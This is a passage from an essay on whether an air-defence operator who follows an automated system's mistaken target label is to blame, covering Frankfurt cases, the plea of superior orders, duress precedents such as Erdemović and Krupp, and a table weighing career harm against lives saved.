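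The operator who had no doubts could press the button without harm to herself, but she had no reason to. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was probably in this position. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's account of responsibility cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters to blame. The test of knowledge avoids at least part of this problem because it covers the operator's reasons as well as her options. If it covered only her options, an operator with no sign that anything was wrong would have no excuse, which is absurd.

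An operator's ignorance is harder to excuse if she missed something obvious. The officer on the USS Vincennes who passed on the false report of a descent could have caught the error by checking his readout, which would have taken a moment. A crew trained to trust the system is less likely to look for evidence that contradicts it, so their ignorance is easier to excuse.

### An operator who wanted to fire

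A different operator at the same console might notice the descent and think the track is probably a friendly aircraft, but fire anyway because he has never fired in combat and wants to. The penalty for holding fire is so harsh that no reasonable person would risk it. He knows this but doesn't think about it, and he would have fired even without the rule. According to the reasonable-alternatives condition, he is not blameworthy, because nobody could reasonably have expected him to hold fire, yet it seems wrong to excuse him.

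This adapts an example from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt considers three versions. In the first, Jones is so stubborn that no threat could affect him. In the second, he panics, forgets his own decision and acts only from fear. In the third, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt holds that the threat excuses Jones only if he panicked. The eager operator acts on his own decision, whereas the operator in the original example fires because of the rule.

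Someone could object that a threatened man can still refuse and take the penalty, so Frankfurt adds a case in which refusal is impossible. Black watches Jones and will force him to decide as Black wants, but only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones makes the decision Black wants on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had been absent. Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place.

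A weapon in automatic mode with an override that doesn't work differs slightly from such a machine, because it guarantees that the aircraft will be destroyed but doesn't control what the operator decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about John Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. He can't leave, so it is unclear whether he is to blame for staying, but he could have decided to try to leave.

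Defenders of the link between blame and alternatives answer Frankfurt in different ways. Widerker would ask what the eager operator should have done instead, and conclude that he isn't blameworthy for firing. Michael McKenna, a philosopher on Frankfurt's side, replies that we should look at what the man actually did and why. Capes tries to satisfy both. He holds that the operator is not to blame for firing, because nobody could reasonably have expected him to avoid it, but is to blame for firing *on his own*, out of eagerness and without any push from the rule. Critics find this distinction artificial. Capes answers that it follows from the same principle, since we could reasonably expect the man not to fire on his own.

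Another answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as a dilemma, concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign determines the decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't determine it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Derk Pereboom responds with the case of a man considering tax fraud who could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason occurred, but none does, so the device stays idle. This dispute matters less for the eager operator, because a threatened court-martial doesn't depend on knowing in advance what he will decide.

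Widerker later gave up the principle of alternative possibilities and, in *A defense of Frankfurt-friendly libertarianism*, developed an account of blame that rejects it, as Frankfurt's does.

Whichever answer is right, almost everyone in this dispute can agree that the eager operator is to blame for something. The reasonable-alternatives condition therefore needs to be qualified so that the lack of an alternative excuses a person only if it helps to explain why she acted. An operator can use this excuse if she fires because of a deference rule, but not if the rule merely applies when she fires.

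Frankfurt's own principle is stricter. It excuses a person only if his sole reason for acting was that he could not have done otherwise. This seems too strict for an operator with mixed motives, who may fire partly to protect the airfield and partly because she fears a court-martial. A fairer test is whether she would have held fire if the rule had allowed it. Frankfurt admits that such motives are very hard to know, but an inquiry would have some evidence, such as whether she voiced her doubt or asked for permission to wait, and how she behaved in exercises without the rule.

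### Whether soldiers must accept higher costs

A soldier may have to hold a position under fire when a civilian would be free to run. If the service can ask an operator to risk death, she can hardly claim that risking punishment for refusing to defer to an automated system was too much to ask.

Her defender can reply that soldiers who accept danger from the enemy haven't also accepted punishment from their own side for refusing to kill friendly aircrew, and that conscripts agreed to neither. The service also trains its soldiers to obey, so it can't appeal to a soldier's courage while ignoring that training.

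The reply is somewhat persuasive if the operator would face a court-martial, especially if she could receive a long sentence. It gives her little excuse if she risks only a stalled career. Someone who has accepted that she might die defending the airfield can also accept a bad performance report for holding fire when she has good evidence for doing so.

### Waiting, asking, reporting and objecting beforehand

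Another objection to the second premise of the operator's argument is that she had options between obedience and outright refusal. With a minute to decide, she could have waited 30 seconds to see whether the track kept descending, asked headquarters whether an aircraft was due, or told her supervisor what she had noticed. Weeks earlier, she could have objected to the rule.

Each of these options also has to pass the four tests. Waiting is the easiest to defend, because it needs no working radio and would probably have saved the Tornado. Asking headquarters works only if somebody there can answer in time. Telling a supervisor lets someone with more authority decide, but only if he isn't bound by the same rule. Objecting beforehand puts no one at risk of a missile, but a junior operator's objection may change nothing, and she may not yet know that the system makes this kind of mistake.

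Blaming her for an earlier failure to object would be an example of what philosophers call tracing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Tom becomes violent when drunk and cannot stop himself from punching someone, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink. An operator who saw the system mislabel aircraft in several exercises and never reported it may similarly be to blame, even if she had no alternative on the night. Tracing is unfair to an operator whose force hid the faults from her, because she had no reason to object.

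The defender can answer that a smaller alternative supports only a smaller charge, so an operator who failed to speak up is to blame for her silence but not for the two deaths. This is reasonable if speaking up would probably have changed nothing. But if she had good reason to wait, and waiting would have saved the crew with little sacrifice on her part, then the smaller alternative was enough to avoid the killing, and she is to blame for the killing.

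The system's mode therefore affects the operator's excuse. In semi-automatic mode she can wait without openly refusing, and a deference rule removes this option only if it also sets a deadline. In automatic mode she can gain time only by halting the system, which the rule forbids.

### Lives against careers

The operator's defender can agree that two lives matter more than anybody's career and still argue that a threat to her career could excuse her. If the threatened harm to her had been worse than the harm she did, her act might have been justified, and she would need no excuse. Brink and Nelkin reserve the excuse of duress for cases in which the threat was substantial but smaller than the wrong. The objection that the lives mattered more therefore establishes only that she acted wrongly, which her defender has already granted.

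The defender can add that at p = 0.4, holding fire carried a 60 per cent chance of letting a real missile through, so she was not choosing between her career and two certain deaths. Members of an inquiry can easily forget this because they know the outcome.

These replies justify excusing an operator who had only a weak doubt and faced a severe penalty, but not one who was almost certain that the aircraft was friendly and fired to keep a promotion. For an operator to be excused, the penalty she faced doesn't have to outweigh the lives at stake, but it must be severe enough that a decent person might have fired to avoid it.

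### Excuses that come in degrees

The operator's argument would clear her of all blame, but pressure, doubt and training vary by degree. Brink and Nelkin hold that responsibility varies with these factors, so a person who faces a hard choice may still be partly responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise notes that threats range from mild to overwhelming, and that there is no clear point at which they remove a person's alternatives. On this view, a deference rule should usually reduce the operator's blame without eliminating it.

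The defender's best reply is that an excuse can be complete if an alternative fails a test completely. An operator whose override did not work could not have stopped the launch, and one who had no sign of a mistake had no reason to try. It would be strange to blame either of them a little for the launch because other operators have weaker excuses. The defender might also warn that partial excuses are often overlooked in practice. Brink and Nelkin complain that American criminal law leaves most partial excuses to sentencing, where judges can largely choose whether to consider them, and they favour a third verdict for people who are guilty but only partly responsible.

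That is a good reason to change the available verdicts, but it doesn't turn a partial excuse into a full one. A military board already has more options than a criminal court, because it can choose a reprimand, further training or no action. If an operator feared a court-martial, the board would have to ask how strong her doubt was, what punishment she had been led to expect, and whether she could have waited.

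## Superior orders

The operator at the airfield can also argue in her defence that a commander required her to engage whatever the system labelled hostile and that soldiers have to obey their commanders. Lawyers call this the plea of superior orders. It became notorious after the Second World War, when defendants used it to excuse mass murder. American and Australian military law and the International Criminal Court still accept it within limits.

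### From Nuremberg to the Rome Statute

Early in the twentieth century, some lawyers held that orders excused soldiers entirely. *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) quotes L. Oppenheim, who wrote in a 1906 treatise that soldiers who commit violations on orders escape punishment because "the commanders alone are responsible". The Allies rejected this view when they tried the Nazi leadership. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter (1945) let judges reduce a sentence because of an order, but not acquit on that ground. *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015) links such outright rejection of the defense to the gravity of the crimes that international tribunals try and the seniority of the defendants. A junior operator who mistakes an aircraft for a missile differs greatly from those defendants.

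The Nuremberg judges left limited room for a defence of superior orders when they remarked in passing on whether a defendant had any moral choice. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, turned the remark into Principle IV, which says that an order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

Principle IV does not define what makes a moral choice impossible. In the debate printed in the International Law Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950), one member, el-Khoury, said that under his country's law an order did not in itself free anyone from responsibility, but that an order from a chief with the power to enforce it might. If Principle IV similarly depends on the force behind an order, the operator, who could have held fire and faced a court-martial, would have to show that the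 likely punishment left her no moral choice.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a more detailed test. Article 33, which Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, reproduces in full, starts from the rule that an order is no excuse. It makes an exception only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The accused had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior concerned.
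2. The accused did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the plea of superior orders is mainly useful to people accused of war crimes.

Article 33 was a compromise. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, writes that one camp in the negotiations wanted no superior orders defence. The other, chiefly the United States, thought it unfair to punish soldiers for obeying orders whose legality is hard to judge in battle. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein argued for the first camp's view until the end of his life, according to Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

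The Court first interpreted Article 33 in 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that ruled Timbuktu. As Vallini reports, the judges defined orders as explicit or implied demands, spoken or written, addressed to particular people or groups, individually or by their functions. They held that an order is manifestly unlawful if its unlawfulness would be obvious to a reasonable person in the circumstances. Vallini thinks this reasonable person must share the accused's role and the knowledge that goes with it, so senior officers will rarely succeed with the plea.

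### American and Australian law

The US Manual for Courts-Martial starts from the opposite presumption. Under Rule 916(d), reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), obedience to orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Manual's commentary adds that a lawful order justifies the act, while an unlawful one can only excuse it.

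Earlier versions of the Manual had a similar test. In *United States v. Calley* (1973), a military appeal court applied it to a lieutenant whose platoon had killed Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. One judge objected that the standard allows a court to convict soldiers who lack ordinary sense and understanding. An inexperienced operator could similarly object that what is obvious to someone who knows the system's faults may not be obvious to her.

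Section 14 of Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 protects a person who obeyed a lawful order. It also protects someone who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. The legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro quotes the section in a paper on military orders and autonomous systems. The section covers only service offences (offences under military law). For war crimes, Australia has a separate defence that closely follows Article 33, as the University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* shows.

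| | Principle IV | Article 33 | Rule 916(d) | Section 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An order is no excuse | An order is no excuse | An order is a defence | An order is a defence |
| Offences | Crimes under international law | Mainly war crimes | Any offence a court-martial tries | Australian service offences |
| Must the accused have had a legal duty to obey? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
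| Does knowing that the order was unlawful defeat the plea? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further test | Was a moral choice possible? | Was the order manifestly unlawful? | Would a person of ordinary sense have known? | Could the accused reasonably have been expected to know? |

The Australian test for service offences is probably the hardest of the last three for a soldier to pass, because a careful operator might be expected to notice that an order is unlawful even when this is not obvious.

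Under the version of the Australian Act published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), a person who negligently causes a death while operating a missile faces up to two years in prison, or up to five if the person was reckless. Disobeying a superior officer's lawful command also carries up to two years. An operator who has doubts about a direct command to fire could therefore face the same maximum sentence for wrongly obeying it as for wrongly refusing.

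### Whether a deference rule is an order

The system's recommendation isn't an order, because a machine is not a superior. The Australian Act defines a superior officer as another member of the force. *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, an article on whether commanders are responsible for autonomous weapons, makes the point that a subordinate must also be a person. If the operator received an order, it was the standing rule that required her to act on the system's label.

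Whether that rule counts as an order depends on its form. The clearest case is a specific command, such as a tactical director telling a battery to engage track 17. American law punishes wilful disobedience of a superior officer most severely, but only if the officer directed the order at the accused personally and required a specific act. In one case that The Orders Project lists, "settle down and be quiet" was too ambiguous to qualify.

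A general rule of engagement, such as "engage every track that the system classifies as hostile", can be an order even though it is not personal in this sense. American law covers standing orders under a separate offence, the Australian Act expressly includes them, and the International Criminal Court's definition covers orders to groups addressed by their functions. If a rule only permits an operator to engage, her plea of superior orders is weak, though the rule may help to explain why she thought firing was lawful.

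Non-binding doctrine has an even weaker claim to be an order, because American courts have refused to treat regulations that only offered guidance as orders whose violation is punishable. But under the Manual, a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service can also create a duty, and neglecting a duty is an offence. An operator might therefore be punished for departing from a procedure that a court would hesitate to call an order.

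Deference that comes from unit culture is the hardest kind to plead as a superior order. The International Criminal Court accepts implied demands, so a commander who marks crews down whenever they question the system's label for a target may have given an order without writing one. But if the crews simply copied one another, there was no demand and so no order to plead.

Most of these American distinctions come from the law on punishing disobedience, and Rule 916(d) does not specify whether they also limit the defence. Limiting it too strictly would be unfair, because an operator should be able to rely on any rule that the force could punish her for ignoring. Otherwise a headquarters could call its deference rule "guidance", train crews to follow it without exception, and leave them without the defence when following the rule went wrong.

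Vallini argues that the plea of superior orders has a rationale separate from duress and ordinary mistake, because armed forces train people to obey instantly and often give them no time to examine an order. This describes a drilled air-defence crew well. But he would excuse only people who have a formal duty to obey and do not actually know that the act is criminal.

Automatic mode raises a further difficulty because the operator obeys by doing nothing. Section 14 covers omissions as well as acts, but in the Al Hassan case the International Criminal Court limited Article 33 to people who commit a crime, not those who only assist or contribute to one. If a court decided that the commander who switched on automatic mode committed the crime, and the operator who let the launch proceed only assisted, that operator might be unable to plead superior orders, while an operator who pressed the button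 could. In Articles of War, Langmack criticises the Court's distinction because a soldier ordered to assist in a crime faces the same dilemma as one ordered to commit it.

### Why manifest illegality fits deference rules badly

Courts developed the test of manifest illegality for orders that are obviously wrong. In 1921 a German court convicted two officers who had helped to fire on the lifeboats of the Llandovery Castle, a hospital ship that their submarine had sunk. The court reasoned that everyone knew firing on lifeboats was a crime, so the officers' orders did not excuse them. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual still gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

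A soldier who carefully reads an order to engage what the system labels hostile will find nothing criminal in it, because the problem lies in the facts about a particular track.

A trial in Hamburg in 1946 came closer to this situation. Gerhard Grumpelt, a German naval officer, had scuttled two submarines after Germany agreed to hand them over. He said he had received an order to scuttle them and that nobody had told him about the surrender terms that made it unlawful. The court did not accept his account. Vallini thinks the court would have acquitted him if it had accepted it, because he would have lacked the necessary guilty state of mind.

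For a misled operator, mistake is usually a better defence than superior orders. Vallini gives the example of a pilot who bombs what his superior has described as a weapons depot, when only civilians live there. The pilot does not know that he is attacking civilians, so he lacks the intent that the crime requires, whether the false information came from an order or from somewhere else. Even carelessness would not normally make him guilty of an international crime, although it could matter under a country's own law.

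An operator who sincerely believes that a friendly aircraft is a missile has made a mistake of fact. The plea of superior orders mainly covers people who know what they are doing but wrongly think the law allows it.

The plea of superior orders becomes important when the operator doubts the system's label. A court can then describe her order as "engage tracks labelled hostile", which sounds lawful, or as "fire at this aircraft", which may not. Under the first description, she has a strong defence in American law and perhaps a complete justification. That description is easier to apply when the rule is more general. An order to shoot down an approaching airliner would be plainly criminal, but obeying a rule to engage every track labelled hostile could kill the same passengers, even though the rule would not look unlawful to anyone who read it.

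A court could avoid this result by extending a principle in the US law of war manual, that nobody should read an order as implicitly authorising violations of the law of war. It could hold that a rule for stopping missiles never required the operator to fire at what she could see was an airliner. This reading is better because it focuses on what she knew about the track. An operator who had no sign of a mistake could still plead mistake of fact.

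A deference rule can also be unlawful in itself, for example if it forbids operators from stopping an attack on a clearly civilian target. But a junior operator may not recognise this, particularly when lawyers disagree about how much checking the law requires. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared German commanders over an order to use prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on this was unclear.

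### The airfield case with different evidence

Suppose first that the operator notices nothing odd. The track fits a missile, no friendly reply arrives, and she fires as the rule requires. Her mistake about the facts should protect her, and she could also plausibly plead superior orders because she followed the rule.

In the original case, she notices the slow, steady descent. The victims are friendly aircrew, so a war-crimes charge is unlikely, and she would probably face a charge such as negligence under her own country's military law. A person of ordinary sense would not conclude from the descent that the rule was unlawful, so her plea of superior orders may succeed even though she had good reason to think that firing was wrong.

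Under section 14, the defence of obeying a lawful order does not depend on what the person knew. If the rule was lawful and covered the launch, an operator who was 95 per cent sure that the aircraft was friendly would have the same defence as one who had no doubts about launching. A court would probably try to avoid that conclusion, perhaps by holding that no lawful rule requires soldiers to knowingly kill their own aircrew.

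Suppose that the track is an airliner whose pilot has just asked on the radio for permission to land, and that the operator believes him, so she knows she is about to destroy an airliner. Almost anyone would recognise that firing is unlawful, and the rule's lack of an exception for airliners should not excuse her.

### Walker-Munro's duty to verify

Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders when autonomous systems are introduced, but that the duty changes in form. Soldiers may still presume that an order is lawful if nothing about it is clearly illegal, but they must ask for clarification if it is ambiguous and refuse if it plainly involves illegal conduct. When an order depends on an automated system, they must also learn how the system reaches its recommendations and take reasonable steps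 to validate them.

Ground, aerial or satellite observation could provide such a check. Walker-Munro also wants commanders to set up procedures for questioning a system's data, and warns that earlier reliability is "no surety for future performance". That is true, but a good record is still evidence of reliability, as in his own example of an airline passenger who reasonably trusts an autopilot without understanding it.

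One objection is that operators can't verify information when the rule gives them no means to check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for instance, had almost nothing to check the label against. American policy allows for part of this objection. The law of war manual limits the duty to refuse when a subordinate is not competent to judge whether an order is lawful, and it does not require subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of legality.

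Walker-Munro can reply that he asks only for reasonable steps, that an emergency affects what is reasonable, and that commanders share the duty. This answers the objection, but it means that under his proposal an operator in a badly equipped battery would have to do little, while the people who sent her there would have to do a great deal.

The duty applies more strongly in the case of Lavender, where the officers said further checks were possible but not required. The operator at the airfield noticed the odd descent without a further check, and her difficulty was whether she could act on it.

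### A wider duty to disobey

The legal scholar Mark Osiel argued in *Obeying Orders* (1998) that the test of manifest illegality is too lenient because it excuses soldiers whenever an order's unlawfulness isn't glaring, although many atrocities begin with ambiguous or doubtful orders. He proposed asking instead whether the soldier's mistake about the order was reasonable in the circumstances. He argued that this would not ruin discipline, because modern armies depend more on initiative and judgement among junior soldiers than on automatic obedience.

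Some countries already go further than the American rule. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Section 14 of the Australian Act, with its test of what a soldier could reasonably have known, is close to Osiel's proposal.

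One reply is that an armed force needs discipline and cannot work if its members treat every order as open to debate. Vallini argues that prompt obedience has to be the norm and disobedience the exception, partly because discipline in war protects the soldiers' own lives. He thinks a law that ignored this would never take hold in training. The reply is persuasive in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act and other people depend on its response. Acting on every doubt can also lead to more deaths than it prevents, as in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations.

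Osiel's standard, which excuses reasonable mistakes, doesn't require operators to act on every doubt. An operator who follows a reliable system despite a hunch has made a reasonable mistake if the system is wrong. Her mistake is not reasonable if she ignored a contradictory flight plan on her desk. The standard would suit automated weapons better than manifest illegality does if courts applied it to the decision to fire as well as to the wording of the rule. It would also fit a rule that allows overrides only on specific contrary evidence.

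### Authority, knowledge and alternatives

The plea of superior orders and the reasonable-alternatives condition can lead to different conclusions. The plea depends on whether someone with authority gave the order and what the accused knew about its lawfulness, while the condition depends on what else she could reasonably have done.

Suppose the system is in semi-automatic mode, the operator's rule sets no deadline, and she could safely wait 30 seconds to see whether the track keeps descending. She fires at once because the rule says to engage. She may well have a valid plea of superior orders, since the rule came from her commander and looked lawful. But waiting would have been easy and would have saved two lives, so she deserves some blame even if a court acquits her.

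An order to defer to the system still gives an operator some moral excuse, because she can reasonably assume that headquarters tested the system and knows more about it than she does, as the Patriot crews of 2003 presumably did. But this excuse depends on what she had reason to believe, so it weakens as she gains evidence that the system has mislabelled a target.

The opposite case is a soldier whose officer orders him to shoot a prisoner and threatens to kill him if he refuses. He knows the order is criminal, so the plea of superior orders fails under Article 33, Rule 916(d) and section 14. He may still have had no alternative that he could reasonably be expected to take. Principle IV fits his situation better than the later rules do, because it makes responsibility depend on whether a moral choice was possible, but in modern law his defence would be duress.

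## Duress and the threat of a ruined career

Duress is the plea that a person acted under a threat of serious harm they could not reasonably be expected to resist. The operator at the airfield might also plead duress. She had reason to expect that holding fire would damage her career and perhaps lead to a court-martial, though nobody threatened to kill her.

### The legal elements

Article 31(1)(d) of the *Rome Statute* excludes criminal responsibility for duress if all of these conditions hold:

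1. There was a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or somebody else.
2. The threat caused the conduct.
3. The accused acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat.
4. The accused did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they were trying to avoid.

The threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control.

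The American test is stricter. Rule 916(h), in the same manual as the American rule on obedience to orders, requires a reasonable fear that the accused or another innocent person would immediately be killed or seriously injured. The fear must last throughout the act. The defence fails if the accused had a reasonable chance to avoid the act without exposing anyone to the threatened harm, and it does not cover killing an innocent person. In *United States v. Rankins*, a military appeals court described this defence as covering crimes committed because of "unlawful coercion by third parties".

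Losing a promotion or being dismissed fails the first condition of both tests because neither causes bodily harm. A lawful prison sentence is neither serious bodily harm nor unlawful coercion. American law allows a death sentence for wilfully disobeying a superior officer in wartime. That is the right kind of threat, but it is hardly imminent, because the sentence could follow only after a trial.

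Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence of Duress*, reports that both the trial and appeal judges at the International Criminal Court rejected the duress plea of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, because he had not faced imminent death or serious harm. Judge Mindua criticised that reading of imminence as too narrow and accepted duress in the Al Hassan case. Even under a broader reading, a bad performance report would not count as bodily harm.

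The operator might more easily meet the proportionality condition. If her doubt was weak, she thought she was probably stopping a missile, so she did not intend to cause a greater harm than she avoided. But she would also need to meet the other conditions, and it is hard to argue that firing at once was necessary because in semi-automatic mode she could often have waited.

She did face one apparent threat of death, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was coming straight at them. Such a danger could count as a circumstance beyond their control, but it would have given them a reason to fire even without a deference rule. Lawyers would more naturally treat their case as self-defence based on a mistake.

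The American rule that excludes killing an innocent person from the duress defence matters mainly when the threat is severe. If somebody held a gun to the operator's head and made her fire at a friendly aircraft, she would have no complete defence to a charge of killing its crew. A charge of neglecting her duty to check the track might fall outside the exclusion, since killing is not an element of that offence, but the defence would still require a threat of death or serious injury.

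### Erdemović

Dražen Erdemović faced that kind of threat. He was a 23-year-old private in a Bosnian Serb sabotage unit, a locksmith by training, who said he had joined the army to feed his family. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit went to a collective farm near Pilica. Buses brought in Muslim men, aged roughly 17 to 60, who had surrendered. Soldiers led them off in groups of about ten, lined them up facing away and shot them, killing hundreds.

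The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, tried him. Its *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998) quotes his testimony that he refused at first, and that the group's leader told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. Erdemović said he would have run away if he had been alone, but he had a wife and a baby son. He estimated that he killed about 70 people, and the prosecution put the figure at up to a hundred. The prosecutor agreed that he had acted under threat of death.

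A first panel of judges sentenced Erdemović to ten years in prison. On appeal in October 1997, the judges split three to two on whether duress could acquit him. The majority ruled that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who commits a war crime or crime against humanity by killing innocent people, according to ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997), a press release summarizing the opinions.

Judges McDonald and Vohrah, two of the majority, found no settled international rule on whether duress is a defence to murder. Civil-law countries such as Germany generally allow it, while common-law countries such as England do not. The judges found that all these systems treat a person who acts under duress as less blameworthy, and they turned to policy to decide how far to apply that principle. They thought the law should guide soldiers and protect the people at their mercy, and that allowing the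 defence would let criminals shield their agents from punishment by threatening them. They also thought it fair to expect more resistance from "a trained fighter, whose job necessarily entails the occupational hazard of dying". In their view, a court could still take the duress into account in sentencing, and in some cases impose no punishment.

Judge Antonio Cassese, who presided, dissented. He reasoned that if there is no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress has to apply, and judges should not fill the gap with policy. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (Cassese, 1997) draws four conditions from earlier cases: an immediate threat to life or limb, no adequate means of escape, a crime not out of proportion to the threat, and an accused who had not brought the situation on himself. Cassese accepted that someone who kills to save his own life usually fails the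 test of proportion. But if others would have killed the victims anyway, refusing would have added one more death and saved nobody. Judge Stephen, the other dissenter, pointed out that the old English authorities, who held that a man should die himself before he kills an innocent, never considered a man whose death could not save the victim.

Cassese's reasoning on doomed victims seems right about blame, if the facts are clear. It is hard to say what Erdemović should have done for the men in front of him, other than die with them. The majority answers that soldiers will claim such facts too easily and that commanders will learn to manufacture them. Those risks are a reason to demand strong proof, and they support a strict legal rule more than a moral judgement on a man whose account the prosecutor accepted.

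Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in March 1998 a new panel sentenced him to five years in prison (ICTY, 1998). The judges counted the scale of the killing against him, since he had kept shooting for most of the day.

Neither the majority nor Cassese gives the operator at the airfield much help. The majority would refuse her a complete defence even if she had faced death. Cassese's exception doesn't apply, because holding fire would have saved the aircrew. He also held that a person who pleads duress after a manifestly unlawful order must first have refused it and obeyed only when threatened. An operator who noticed the odd descent and fired without objecting would fail that requirement too, though she might reply that her order was not manifestly unlawful and that she had only a minute.

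### Krupp, Flick and the loss of a position

The closest precedents on threats to a career come from American military tribunals at Nuremberg, which tried German industrialists for using forced labour. The defendants argued that the state had set their production quotas and allocated the workers, and that refusal would have brought terrible consequences. They called this defence necessity, a term the tribunals also used for duress.

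*The Krupp Trial* (1948), a report on the case against the owner and managers of the Krupp steel and arms firm, sets out the test. The accused must have acted to avoid an evil "both serious and irreparable", had no other adequate escape, and used a remedy that was not out of proportion. The tribunal rejected the plea for two reasons. The firm had ardently wanted forced labour, so the threats had not made its managers do anything they would otherwise have refused. At worst, Alfried Krupp would probably have lost his plant and the others their posts. The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants on the forced labour charge.

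The mildness of the threat was only one of the judges' reasons. According to Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, they adopted an American textbook's rule that "fear of the loss of property will not make the defense of duress available". In the judgment, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, the judges added that even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than the workers they exposed to starvation and air raids. They also mentioned how few the defendants were compared with the workers. By the prosecution's count, Krupp had used more than 78,000 foreign workers, prisoners of war and camp inmates.

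The Krupp judgment also mentions General Thoenissen, who suffered the consequence that the defendants said they feared. A document that the defence introduced showed that the German High Command had dismissed him from the service for refusing to deport French workers.

The judges in the Flick case, decided six months earlier, were more lenient. *The Flick Trial* reports that they accepted a defence of necessity for four officials of Friedrich Flick's industrial group because the secret police stood ready to inflict "savage and immediate punishment" on anyone who obstructed the war economy. They refused it to Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss, who had sought a larger production quota for freight cars and helped to procure Russian prisoners to build them. The judges excused the four because they thought the men faced physical danger, not because they might lose positions or property, and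 Heller doubts that they were in such danger. When Flick later testified in another trial, he could not name one industrialist whom the regime had punished for refusing slave labour.

Another charge against Flick involved something closer to careerism. He had belonged to a circle of businessmen who gave money to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and he suggested that he regarded membership as a kind of insurance. According to the report, there was no evidence that he had been compelled to take part, and some less prominent members had left and were still alive.

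These judgments are strong authority that fear for one's career is no defence to a crime one knowingly commits. They carry less weight in the operator's case, because she had a minute to judge an uncertain track, whereas Krupp's managers had years and could see whom they were employing. The managers were also powerful men with influential friends. A junior operator has far fewer ways to resist an institution, but she also needs fewer because she only has to hold fire.

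The tribunals also disagreed about whose view of the danger counts. *The Krupp Trial* reports that the judges looked at what the accused honestly believed. Another Nuremberg tribunal, in the High Command case, also required that a reasonable man would have seen the same danger, Heller writes. In a third trial, members of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS killing squads, claimed that they would have been executed for refusing to shoot Jews, but admitted on the stand that the usual consequence was a transfer. An inquiry into a deference rule could similarly ask what had happened to operators who overrode the system, and whether the accused operator knew.

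### How much a person must bear

Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state law, duress depends on whether "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist. The Code applies this test only to threats of unlawful force, but in moral judgement the same test makes sense for any threat.

Outside war, people already expect workers to sometimes risk their jobs rather than endanger others. Suppose a bus company threatens to fire a driver unless he takes out a bus whose brakes he suspects are failing. Most people would expect him to refuse if he had good evidence that the brakes were failing, even though he couldn't be sure that anyone would be hurt. They would be more forgiving of him for driving if he had heard only a faint squeal and the company fired drivers for every false alarm.

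The operator's case has the same structure, and the earlier figures for career damage and lives saved can be used to roughly quantify it. If p is the chance that the aircraft is friendly, and only a wrong override damages her career, by 100 units, then holding fire adds an expected 100(1 − p) units of career damage and saves 3p − 1 lives on average.

| Chance that the aircraft is friendly | Lives saved on average by holding fire | Added career damage | Damage per life saved |
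|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.2 | 60 | 300 |
| 60 per cent | 0.8 | 40 | 50 |
| 95 per cent | 1.85 | 5 | About 3 |

At 40 per cent, she would give up the equivalent of three careers for each life saved, compared with about a thirtieth of a career at 95 per cent. Under these incentives, the threat to her career excuses her least when she has the strongest reason to think the system is wrong.

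Suppose instead a harsher rule, under which she loses 100 units more by overriding the system than by following it, whether or not she was right. At 95 per cent, she then loses about 54 units per life saved, twenty times as much as before. This is still only about half a career for a life, and a person of reasonable firmness should accept it. But at 60 per cent she loses 125 units per life saved, and it becomes much easier to understand a decent operator who fires.

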